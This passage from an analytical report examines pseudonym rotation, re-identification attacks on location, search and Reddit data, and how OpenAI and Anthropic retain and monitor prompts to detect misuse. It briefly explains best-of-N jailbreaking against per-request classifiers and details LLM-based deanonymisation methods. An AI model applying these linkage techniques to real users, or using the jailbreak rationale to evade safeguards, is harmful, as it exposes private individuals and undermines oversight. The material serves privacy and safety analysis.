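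The same is true of credit card records. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of records for 1.1 million people and found that the places and times of four purchases were enough to pick out 90 percent of them. Knowing the price of a purchase made this easier still. Hardly any two people visit the same four shops on the same four days, even if the shops are busy.

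Many people can be identified from the approximate locations of their home and workplace. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, calculated the size of the anonymity set, which is the number of US workers who share both a home area and a workplace area. When an observer knows each location to the nearest census block, the median set is one person. It is 21 for the larger census tracts and 34,980 for counties. Schneier (2009), in a blog post of the same title, notes that a tract has an average of 1,500 people, and that 5 percent of workers are unique even at that level. This is because few of the people who live in one tract work in any particular other tract. People who live and work in different regions, like the nurse, are even easier to identify.

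Finding someone's home does not always reveal their name. *Connected Vehicles* cites research in which an algorithm located the homes of 85 percent of a group of Detroit drivers from a week of pseudonymous GPS data. But it also reports that looking up addresses in a reverse telephone directory gave the right name for only 5 percent of drivers. An observer with better records, such as an employer's list of staff addresses, would presumably identify more drivers.

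### How short a segment has to be

Rotation cuts a long trace into segments, one for each pseudonym. It protects someone with unusual movements only if each segment is too short to be distinctive. If a commuter changes her pseudonym every midnight, Monday's and Tuesday's segments both include her home and workplace. An observer can use those two locations to link the segments, however well hidden she was when her pseudonym changed.

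If she also changes pseudonyms on the way to and from work, and other people are there to mix with, no single pseudonym covers both places. An observer who knows only her home tract can narrow her down to about 1,500 people on average, whereas knowing both her home and work tracts would typically have narrowed her down to 21.

Sung, Levine and Zheleva (2020), in *Protecting Location Privacy from Untrusted Wireless Service Providers*, tested different segment lengths on the movements of real people. Their observer is a mobile-phone company, which always knows which antenna a phone is using. In their proposed system, ZipPhone, a phone waits until it moves from one antenna to another, disconnects for a random time of up to 30 seconds, and reconnects under a new pseudonym, which it keeps for about ten minutes. The phone is online 95 percent of the time, and users don't have to coordinate their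 changes.

Sung and colleagues simulated this with records from two groups of university phone users, one in Buffalo and one at MIT, with 100 to 150 active users. The company has two months of records labelled with each user's name, from which it calculates how often each user goes from any given antenna to any other. In the third month, it first tries to join anonymous segments by looking for a new pseudonym that appears within 30 seconds at an antenna people often reach from the last one. It then multiplies the probabilities of the moves in a segment for each user and picks the user with the highest result.

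Users who kept to regular routes through popular places gained the most from changing pseudonyms more often. The company identified them 69 percent of the time when they had a permanent pseudonym and 24 percent of the time when they got a new one every ten minutes. They made up only 18 percent of each group. Users who visited places where few others went gained much less. People with irregular habits were hard to identify to begin with, because their past movements were a poor guide to where they would go next.

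In the preprint *ZipPhone* (Sung, Levine and Zheleva, 2020), changing pseudonyms once an hour gave phone users little protection. Sung and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on 25 million phone users across the United States, which found that a new pseudonym every day was enough to anonymise the records suitably. The two results are not directly comparable, since the phone company in the ZipPhone study has a labelled history of every user. But the ZipPhone users also had far fewer people to hide among. They were a group of 100 to 150 people "in the same locale", and Sung and colleagues expect a larger group to have more privacy.

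Users who stuck to the protective schedule would miss about four of their 24 calls a month because their phones would be offline at the time. Keeping phones connected during calls caused no measurable loss of privacy, but keeping them connected whenever the screen was on reduced privacy by about two percentage points.

Short segments are harder to achieve in a sparse region, because an observer can link the old and new segments when someone changes pseudonym alone. In the earlier illustration, a share e^(−2rt) of changes happen alone, so an observer can follow someone through an average of 1/(1 − e^(−2rt)) pseudonyms before anybody else is present at a change. That is 1.2 pseudonyms with 60 arrivals an hour and 5.5 with six. At six arrivals an hour, someone who changes every ten minutes leaves trails averaging about 55 minutes, close to the hourly change that Sung and colleagues found of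 little use. This estimate assumes that one other person is always enough to end a trail, so actual trails may be longer.

For the patient with the rare disease, even a segment of one prompt may be too long.

### Decoy vehicles

Vaas, Khodaei and colleagues proposed in *Nowhere to hide?* that when too few cars are present, a radio unit at the junction should broadcast messages from cars that don't exist. If two real cars enter a zone with four exits and leave by two of them, the unit creates two decoys that appear to leave by the other two. When there is enough real traffic, it creates none.

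The unit gives every legitimate vehicle a compact list of the decoys' pseudonyms, so that the vehicle can ignore their messages and its driver doesn't brake for a car that isn't there. The unit has to encrypt the list, because an eavesdropper who could read it could discard the decoys too. The design also requires drivers to tell the unit which route they intend to take, which creates a new privacy risk.

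A decoy also has to move like a real car. The unit in this design computes a decoy's route in advance, but traffic may not develop as predicted. If a decoy then appears less than a car's length from another vehicle, an eavesdropper knows that one of them is fake. When Khodaei and Papadimitratos tested the design with decoys for half of all vehicles, the eavesdropper still linked about 50 percent of pseudonyms.

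In their own version, some of the real cars broadcast the decoys' messages and adjust them to the traffic. Each decoy copies the length of a real car and leaves by a different exit. When half of all cars broadcast decoys, the eavesdropper's success rate over the whole day fell from 68 to about 18 percent. If only one or two cars are in a zone, the radio unit creates decoys for all of them. At one in the morning, when drivers would otherwise have had the least cover, the eavesdropper linked only 7 to 9 percent.

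Khodaei and Papadimitratos put the average extra load from decoys at about 5 milliseconds of computing per second for a car and 45 kilobytes per second of radio traffic for a roadside unit. That load is small, but decoys have other drawbacks. A camera at the exit would show which cars are real. An eavesdropper with good equipment could also notice that a car and its decoy are transmitting from the same spot. Decoys protect drivers less well from the operators of the roadside units, because the units hand out the decoys and so can recognize them. Operators who used half of the units to spy on drivers linked about 36 percent of pseudonyms without decoys and 27 percent when every car had one. Khodaei and Papadimitratos had not yet tested how decoys affect safety applications.

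Decoys helped very little for the drivers the eavesdropper could still follow. When half the cars had decoys, he tracked far fewer vehicles, but the average tracking distance fell only from 2,093 to 1,960 metres.

### Getting other people to change

Drivers can also create a mix zone wherever they meet. One car proposes a change by radio, and all the cars nearby briefly stop transmitting, then resume under new pseudonyms. This method needs other cars nearby, though it needs no equipment at the junction. In some schemes, the cars swap pseudonyms instead of taking new ones. Khodaei and Papadimitratos object that nobody could then hold a driver responsible for messages sent under a particular pseudonym.

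The other drivers must also be willing. New pseudonyms usually come from an outside authority and may be in limited supply. While a device is silent, nobody can reach it, and afterwards the network has to update its routes. Freudiger and colleagues combine these costs into a single number, γ, and compare it with the benefit. They give every user's pseudonym an age, which measures how long an observer has been able to follow her since her last successful change. When users meet, each decides whether to change without knowing what the others will do:

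- If she changes and at least one other person does too, the age of her pseudonym drops to zero.
- If she changes alone, its age increases by γ.
- If she refuses, its age stays the same and keeps growing with time.

Let q be the probability that at least one other person changes. For someone whose pseudonym has age z, the expected age is (1 − q)(z + γ) after a change and z after a refusal. If she considers only this one meeting, she should change when z is greater than γ(1 − q)/q.

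Suppose the burden of a change equals that of one extra minute of pseudonym age, and every other driver is willing to change. With 60 arrivals an hour, the chance that another driver is present is 86 percent, and she should change once her pseudonym is about nine seconds old. With six arrivals an hour, the chance is 18 percent, and she should wait until it is four and a half minutes old. But the other drivers can do the same calculation, and if they also wait, q falls further and she should wait even longer. If nobody expects anyone else to change, q is zero and changing is never worthwhile, however old the pseudonym is.

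Freudiger, Manshaei and colleagues (2013), in *Non-cooperative location privacy*, analyse the decision whether to change pseudonyms as a game in which each user wants the most location privacy for the least overhead. They look for Nash equilibria, outcomes where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Under the rules above, one equilibrium is that everyone refuses to change pseudonyms, even though they would all have more privacy if they changed together.

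It is less clear how much a few refusals matter in practice. Khodaei and Papadimitratos let up to half of the cars in their simulation keep their pseudonyms, and during rush hour the eavesdropper did no better at linking the other cars' pseudonyms. They caution that these runs are hard to compare because a different set of cars refused each time. Refusals should do the most harm in sparse regions, where a driver may have only one other car nearby to be confused with.

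An AI provider can avoid the game by replacing every user's pseudonym at midnight, without burdening the users. But it cannot provide more users for each person to hide among. If only two people use a small service just before and after midnight, each has an anonymity set of at most two, and the set is effectively smaller if only one of them writes in Portuguese.

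## What AI providers record to detect misuse, and who can read it

Replacing a user's pseudonym at midnight changes only one of the identifiers that an AI provider receives with each request. Suppose the small service with 200 users a day runs on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to OpenAI's models. When the patient with the rare disease types a question, the service's server sends it to OpenAI in a request.

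### The identifiers in a request

The request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to OpenAI. Each key belongs to an organisation, OpenAI's word for a customer's account, and OpenAI has a billing record for each account. OpenAI also sees the network address of the service's server, which sent the request, but this reveals nothing about where the patient is. If she used ChatGPT directly, OpenAI would see the address of her phone or home network.

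The service can also send a "safety identifier", a string that stands for one end user. OpenAI recommends making it by hashing a username or email address. A hash function always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to reverse. Anthropic's API has a similar optional field. These identifiers let a provider that detects misuse act against one user instead of the whole service.

A hashed email address is a permanent pseudonym, because the same address gives the same hash every day. Anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash them all and look for matches. To rotate the identifier, the service could hash each user's account number together with a secret key that it replaces every day. If it destroyed the old key at midnight and kept no table matching pseudonyms to accounts, even its own staff could not later work out whose they were.

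| What OpenAI receives | What it points to | Does a new safety identifier each day change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety identifier | One end user | Yes |
| API key | The service, or one of its applications | No |
| Organisation and billing record | The company behind the service | No |
| Network address | The service's server | No |
| Time and length of the request | The user's habits | No |
| Prompt and response | Whatever the user wrote about | No |

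OpenAI can tell from the API key alone that the patient is one of 200 people, even if millions of others use its models through other companies. The group would be smaller if the service used a separate key for each hospital, and rotating the safety identifier would be pointless if it used one for each user.

### What OpenAI keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for most uses of its API for up to 30 days. These logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of misuse. OpenAI keeps logs longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

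The 30-day limit also restricts how far back a reader of the logs can link questions. If the patient uses the service every day, the logs contain about 30 of her pseudonyms at any time. Her questions from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are in the logs together for 28 days, which gives an analyst plenty of time to connect them.

OpenAI may hold copies of prompts and responses outside its abuse logs, because it also stores "application state", the data that some features need to work. One of its main interfaces stores responses for 30 days by default, and another stores whole conversations until the customer deletes them. Account details, usage statistics and billing information belong to a separate category, "system data", which contains no prompts or responses.

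Customers who don't want their prompts in the abuse logs can apply to OpenAI for one of two arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of those logs. Zero data retention does the same and also stops the main text interfaces from storing responses as application state. If OpenAI approves the application, the customer becomes responsible for making sure that users follow OpenAI's rules.

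Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags, so that staff can review them. It may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its processors for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. Anthropic keeps classifier results under its zero-retention agreements and can store prompts where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse.

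Even so, zero data retention protects the patient from linkage better than pseudonym rotation does. Once the model has answered, no text remains that could connect Tuesday's question to Wednesday's. A classifier result may remain, but because her questions are harmless, it will look much like everyone else's. Zero data retention also prevents the provider from comparing an attacker's requests from one day to the next.

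OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after telling the customers in writing. It may then store their prompts on its own infrastructure in encrypted logs, which only automated systems may read unless the law requires human review. Under a stricter arrangement, Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff may read whatever the classifiers flag as a possible violation. OpenAI limits this to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

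### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic made retention a general condition of using its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept all prompts and outputs from what it calls "covered models" for at least 30 days. The first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also lists their successors, most recently Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November.

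The rule affected organisations with zero-retention agreements, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They can still use older models without retention, but have to turn retention on in any workspace where they want to use a covered model. The rule made no difference to people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

The main reason Anthropic gives for retaining data, in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that examined each request separately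 could miss the repetition that reveals the attack. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which can last much longer.

Stolen passwords and keys are another concern. A thief who uses a company's API key looks like the company until somebody notices a change in the key's traffic, and noticing it requires a record of what the traffic was like before. Rotating end users' identifiers need not interfere with this check, since the key stays the same.

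By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each time they do, the system records it in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

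The same article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, also declined because it did not want to give Anthropic those puzzles. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if competitors had no such rule.

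Anthropic has since made a temporary exception for the Fable models, but not for the Mythos models. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications, and some companies that build products on Claude may offer the same to their business customers. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives. Anthropic can withdraw the exception, which is meant to last until customers can move to a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

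### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that a provider needs some context over time to detect certain risks, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Its answer, Private Safety Processing, keeps that context out of its employees' sight. OpenAI began introducing the system to API customers on 22 September 2026, and its documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper and an implementation guide. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consultancy, summarises the guide. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives the following sequence for a customer with zero data retention:

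1. A classifier checks the prompt and response on their own, as it did before.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy happens to select it, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
3. The system writes this record to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
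4. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to where the record is stored, but no copy of the record.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to show OpenAI some of the content, for instance to appeal.

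If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. Customer-managed keys are optional, however, and Convective's wording suggests that the protection is weaker without them.

Under the sampling policy, the system can store prompts from a user who has done nothing suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that it stores one exchange in 100 at random. The chance that it stores at least one of the patient's three questions is then about 3 percent, and the chance that it stores all three is one in a million. Someone who asks thirty questions about growing a pathogen would probably trigger the classifier several times, so the system would store far more of his exchanges. Selective storage therefore gives ordinary users some protection against linkage, but it gives little to people whose prompts look dangerous, including virologists with a legitimate reason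 to ask such questions.

The index matters as much as the stored text. Software needs a way to link related exchanges, such as an organisation, a safety identifier or similar content. Convective doesn't list what the index contains. If it includes safety identifiers and times, OpenAI could see from it that one pseudonym was behind twelve stored exchanges on a Tuesday night, though not what they were about. If the customer rotates its safety identifiers daily, the index alone would not connect that pseudonym to the same user's pseudonym on Wednesday.

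Some OpenAI customers can instead have their prompts stored on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's August preview described a version in which only the customer holds the keys. Either way, the product is for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that people with consumer ChatGPT accounts, who never had zero data retention, do not benefit from it.

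### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic has published less about its own system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the data Anthropic needs for monitoring in the customer's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer controls the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff handle them.

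Customers can choose these parts separately. For example, a company could use its own encryption keys while leaving its data in Anthropic's storage. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but a customer that stores its own data pays its cloud provider for the storage.

The announcement contains no technical design, so it is unclear how Anthropic's software gets access to the keys and whether Anthropic also receives any signal when an alert goes out. The phrase "rolling window of traffic" suggests that the system stores more than OpenAI's flagged and sampled exchanges. If so, it would catch more attacks whose individual prompts look harmless, but it would also store more of the patient's questions. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Its list of covered models, updated in November, still describes the system as not yet introduced.

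Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries. Some told the company that only their own employees may review certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. But the system creates extra work for customers because, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes, their security teams now have to handle the alerts themselves.

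### Reading records and linking them

OpenAI and Anthropic have built systems that depend on linking records. Their software cannot recognise 300 variations of one prompt as an attack unless the prompts are already linked or it can infer that they belong together. The companies restrict who can read the linked records, whereas pseudonym rotation limits anyone's ability to link them.

| Arrangement | Prompts stored for monitoring | Where | People who may read them |
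|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Most, up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | None, except flagged images | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, for those images |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled, 30 days | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic, covered models | All, at least 30 days | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Approved reviewers, if flagged |
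| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A rolling window | Customer's cloud storage, if it chooses | Customer's staff |

If the patient's service uses Private Safety Processing and gives her a permanent safety identifier, OpenAI's employees cannot read her questions, but the company's software can link any that the system has stored. If the service instead keeps OpenAI's default logs and rotates her identifier daily, an analyst with access to those logs can read everything she wrote and, because her disease is so rare, link her questions from different days by their content.

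Restricted access no longer protects users if a thief gets both the stored records and the keys. With permanent identifiers, he would have up to 30 days of connected history for every user with several records in storage. If the identifiers had rotated, he would still have to link the records by their content. A provider could combine restricted access with rotating identifiers, though this would make slow attacks harder to detect. It could also limit what analysts can read, as Anthropic does with Clio, a tool that shows them summaries of groups of conversations.

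Moving the records to the customer means the patient has to worry about the customer's staff rather than the AI provider's. The small service issues the daily pseudonyms, and under Private Safety Processing it also has the stored prompts. An employee with access to both wouldn't need to link prompts by their content. The same goes for people who use an AI model through their employer. A bank may be glad that Anthropic's staff cannot read its employees' prompts, but an employee with a question about a diagnosis might rather have it read by a stranger at Anthropic than by a colleague in the security department.

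### Can anyone check?

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that a promise about employees does not cover the provider's systems. To look for misuse, software that the provider wrote has to decrypt and read the prompts, wherever they are stored. The article also criticizes both companies for not having published an independent audit or their criteria for unsafe use. It appeared before OpenAI introduced its system, when the white paper had been promised but not yet published. But a white paper describes a design, so customers would still need a way to confirm that OpenAI's computers follow it.

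In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says OpenAI's design is entirely feasible because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation. He thinks verification is the hard part, and says no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In his view, Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer.

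The companies have partly answered these doubts. Customers with Private Safety Processing can compare the alerts they receive with the records in their own storage, and Anthropic offers eligible organisations logs that show when its staff have accessed their data. These measures help customers notice some kinds of improper access, but they would not reveal whether the provider's software had copied a prompt while scanning it, before anything reached the customer's storage.

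Remote attestation could address this. A processor with security features computes a kind of fingerprint of the program it is running and signs it. A customer's computer compares that fingerprint with the published one and sends nothing if they differ. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that works this way. The user's phone checks the program against a ledger kept by a third party, then encrypts its request so that only the checked program can read it. The phone also connects through a relay run by another company, so Meta doesn't learn the phone's network address and can't use it to link requests.

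Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to inspect the program to confirm that it does only what the provider claims. Inspection complicates misuse detection because an attacker who can study a classifier can look for ways around it, and every update to the classifier needs a new inspection. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, presents attestation and related methods as stronger guarantees than policy alone. But in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali also lists software updates, appeals and the question of whom to trust among the unsolved problems.

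### Courts

A court can order a provider to keep logs that it has promised to delete after 30 days. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

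In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the other side a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that identified the users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A protective order restricts who can see the conversations and what they may do with them.

The sampling probably prevents more linkage than the removal of names does. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations. If the total was 20 billion, the sample contains one in 1,000. A user with 500 conversations would then have a 39 percent chance of appearing in the sample at least once and a 9 percent chance of appearing more than once. Most people in the sample would have only one conversation there, so there would be no others to link it to. But someone whose one sampled conversation includes a CV could still be identified if the software that removes identifying details leaves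 in enough of his career.

Rotating pseudonyms can help protect users from a court order if the provider has already destroyed the table that links pseudonyms to accounts. A judge cannot order a company to produce a table that no longer exists, though the judge can order it to start keeping one. Access rules like Anthropic's don't offer this protection, because they govern the company's staff and a court can require the company to hand over whatever it has.

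It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to produce records in a customer's storage. In US civil cases, a party generally has to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". OpenAI doesn't possess the records that Private Safety Processing leaves with a customer, but it has an index of them and software that reads them, and a lawyer could argue that this amounts to control. The argument would be weaker if the customer held a key that OpenAI needed to read them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company has addressed the question. A lawyer could also avoid it by subpoenaing the customer. For the small service, that subpoena could cover both the patient's stored prompts and any table showing which pseudonyms were hers.

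## Rare prompts and low-traffic deployments as ways to link sessions

If the small service has destroyed the table that matches pseudonyms to accounts, an outsider who obtains its stored prompts can use only their text and timing to try to follow one user from day to day.

Much of what people write about stays the same from one session to the next, which helps an observer link their prompts even without the speed limits and road maps that rule out candidates in location data. A doctoral student, for example, returns to the same thesis for three years. People also keep their language, their spelling and habits such as thanking the model or never using capitals, and they mention employers, towns and children in passing. Documents are especially easy to match. If someone pastes the same contract into two sessions, an observer can search for identical text. Chaum's mix deletes duplicate messages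 to prevent this, but an AI service has to answer its users even when they repeat themselves.

### Counting in bits

Suppose that 1 in 100 people is a teacher, 1 in 500 keeps bees, and teachers are as likely as anyone else to keep bees. Then 1 in 50,000 people is a teacher who keeps bees. A service with a million users has about 20 of them. If a service with 200 users has one, the chance that there is another among the remaining 199 is about 0.4 percent.

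The same calculation is easier in bits. A trait that a fraction p of people share gives an observer log₂(1/p) bits of information, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Being a teacher gives 6.6 bits here and keeping bees gives 9.0. Since the traits are independent, the bits add up to 15.6. Picking out one person among a million takes 19.9 bits, so the observer is 4.3 bits short, which leaves about 2^4.3, or 20, candidates. Picking out one person among 200 takes only 7.6 bits, about half of what the observer has.

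*PlanTwin* (2026) proposes a privacy design for AI agents that rely on a cloud model, and proves a limit on this kind of linkage. The design gives every object a new random identifier in each session, and an adversary tries to tell whether two sessions concern the same object. Whatever test the adversary uses, he is at most N times as likely to answer yes when the object is the same as when it is different, where N is the number of combinations of values that the details visible in both sessions can take. If the sessions have no details in common, N is 1 and he learns nothing. The proof assumes that all combinations are equally common, but combinations of people's traits are not. A rare combination reveals more than a common one, and for beekeeping teachers the factor is 50,000.

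Traits are often correlated, in which case the observer can't simply add their bits. Suppose that 1 in 100 people is a teacher, 1 in 500 asks for help with marking school exams, and half of those who ask are teachers. If the observer already knows that someone marks exams, learning that they are a teacher adds only 1 bit instead of 6.6. The next table shows how much correlation changes the total for two traits, one found in 1 in 100 people and the other in 1 in 500.

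| How the traits are related | People with both | Matches among a million users | Chance of a second match among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 0.4% |
| Half of those with the rarer trait have the other | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 18% |
| All of those with the rarer trait have the other | 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 33% |

Even in the last row, the odds are two to one that nobody else on the small service matches. Correlation can also help the observer. If teachers rarely kept bees, the few who did would stand out more than the first row suggests.

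The users of a service are not a random sample of the population. On a service for schools, nearly everybody is a teacher, so knowing that a user teaches barely helps an observer tell users apart. Similarly, a patient would be better hidden among 200 people with her disease than among 200 without it, although anyone who found out that she used a service for people with that disease could guess her diagnosis.

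*A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022) gives the formula nw(1 − w)^(n−1) for the chance that a combination shared by a fraction w of people fits exactly one person in a group of n. For beekeeping teachers and a group of 200, the chance is 0.4 percent. This low figure applies to somebody who picks the combination before looking at the records, but the observer here takes it from Tuesday's prompts, so he already knows that one user fits.

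The only teacher who keeps bees among 200 users would be one of about 1,000 in a country of 50 million, so an observer could link her pseudonyms without knowing who she is. But *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) points out that being unique in a sample is enough to identify someone if the attacker knows that she is in the sample and knows the facts that make her unique.

### What AOL's search logs exposed

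In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from around 650,000 people for researchers to use. It had replaced each person's name with a number, which stayed the same for three months. In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, written for the New York Times, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) described how they identified one of these people. No. 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people named Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular subdivision. She was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. The same number linked her to searches for "numb fingers" and "60 single men".

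An extract in Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) mentions that Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses. Her searches were therefore not a reliable record of her own health, but searches about a friend's illness can link two pseudonyms just as well as searches about one's own.

If AOL had changed the numbers every day, a reader who recognised Arnold from one day's searches could have linked only that day's searches to her. To find the rest, he would have had to look for other days when someone searched for Lilburn or the Arnolds, and he would probably have missed the days when she searched only for numb fingers. Daily rotation would therefore have kept much of what embarrassed AOL's users from being linked to them.

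It would not have protected everything, because some queries were revealing on their own. According to FindLaw's *Privacy and Search Engine Data*, people who went through the files claimed to have found dozens or perhaps hundreds of credit card numbers and more than 100 Social Security numbers, which identify their owners under any pseudonym.

Two reporters identified Arnold from her AOL searches. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave the same task to an AI agent with web access. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV, then chose 40 others that each had more than 200 queries and repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources. This one-in-four rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general, because the researchers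 chose histories that were revealing.

The European Union now requires Google to share search data with rival search engines, under much stricter rules. A random identifier covers at most three related queries, and the records give the day of a search but not the time. Google must remove any query containing a name or other term that 50 or fewer signed-in users searched for in the previous 13 months. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share each combination of day, language, region and device type.

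D'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, tried to break this protection. Over three weeks, a team of six compiled profiles of 98,501 people from public sources such as conference programmes, then searched the data for queries they might have made. A typical clue was a traveller's search for the login page of an employer back home. The team proposed 1,972 matches, and Google confirmed 93 of them, or 0.094 percent of the people targeted. Google could not confirm or rule out another 761; if all were correct, the rate would be 0.87 percent.

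Google paid for the study, and the team's ethics board barred them from targeting people they knew, who would have been easier to find. Each confirmed match took only about three hours of work. Still, fewer than one match per 1,000 targets is a low rate for an attack by skilled people with a modern language model. The European Commission, which wrote the rules, also tested linkage directly by trying to group queries by user. When it worked with 1,000 queries at a time, accuracy was as low as 10 percent for moderately similar queries and close to random guessing for dissimilar ones.

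Very short segments can protect people when the data also leaves out rare terms and covers many users. An AI service that rotates pseudonyms may produce short segments, but a small one has only 200 users, and its records contain whatever they typed, including any rare terms.

### Linking two halves of a Reddit history

The teacher who keeps bees is an easy case because somebody has already listed her traits. In practice, an observer has to find such traits in a large amount of ordinary writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, tested how well language models can do this.

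The test most like pseudonym rotation used 5,000 people who had posted on Reddit for at least three years. The researchers split each person's comments into an earlier and a later half and treated the halves as two different users. They removed a full year of comments around the split, so that the halves would not share current events or passing concerns, and required at least 100 comments in each half. To make the task harder, they added the later comments of 5,000 other people, which gave the software 10,000 candidates for each earlier half.

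Language models summarised each half as a list of lasting traits, a search found the most similar candidates, and a model chose among them. The software then ranked its choices by confidence so that it could answer only when it was fairly sure. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it linked about a third of the 5,000 people. An older method, which compared only the lists of communities people had posted in, linked almost nobody, even when the researchers accepted one wrong answer in ten.

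An analyst with 30 days of logs would have to link sessions that are days apart rather than a year apart, when the user may still be dealing with the same illness, deadline or broken program.

In another test, the software looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. With 1,000 candidate accounts and nine in ten of its answers correct, it found 68 percent of the owners. It found 82 percent with 100 candidates and 55 percent with 89,000. The increase from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates lowered the success rate by only 13 percentage points, which the bits calculation helps to explain. An observer needs only about 6.5 more bits to search the larger group, and a long posting history can easily supply them.

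The amount of shared content mattered more. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 9,781 people who had discussed films both in Reddit's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. They gave the software only the films, opinions and dates, and counted how many films each person had mentioned in both places.

| Films mentioned in both places | People | Share linked, with nine answers in ten correct |
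|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48% |

Rotating pseudonyms makes linking harder because the less someone writes under each pseudonym, the less any two of her pseudonyms will have in common. If two sessions share only one ordinary interest, such as a film that thousands of people have seen, they will usually be hard to link. A disease with forty known cases is much stronger evidence that the same person wrote both, even if she mentions it only once in each session.

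In these tests, everyone the software looked for was among the candidates. Someone reading AI records often can't tell whether a user ever came back. Let π be the share of users who have a second pseudonym in the records. If the software links a share T of them correctly and a share M to the wrong person, and also links a share F of the users who never came back to somebody, then the proportion of its answers that are right is

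πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

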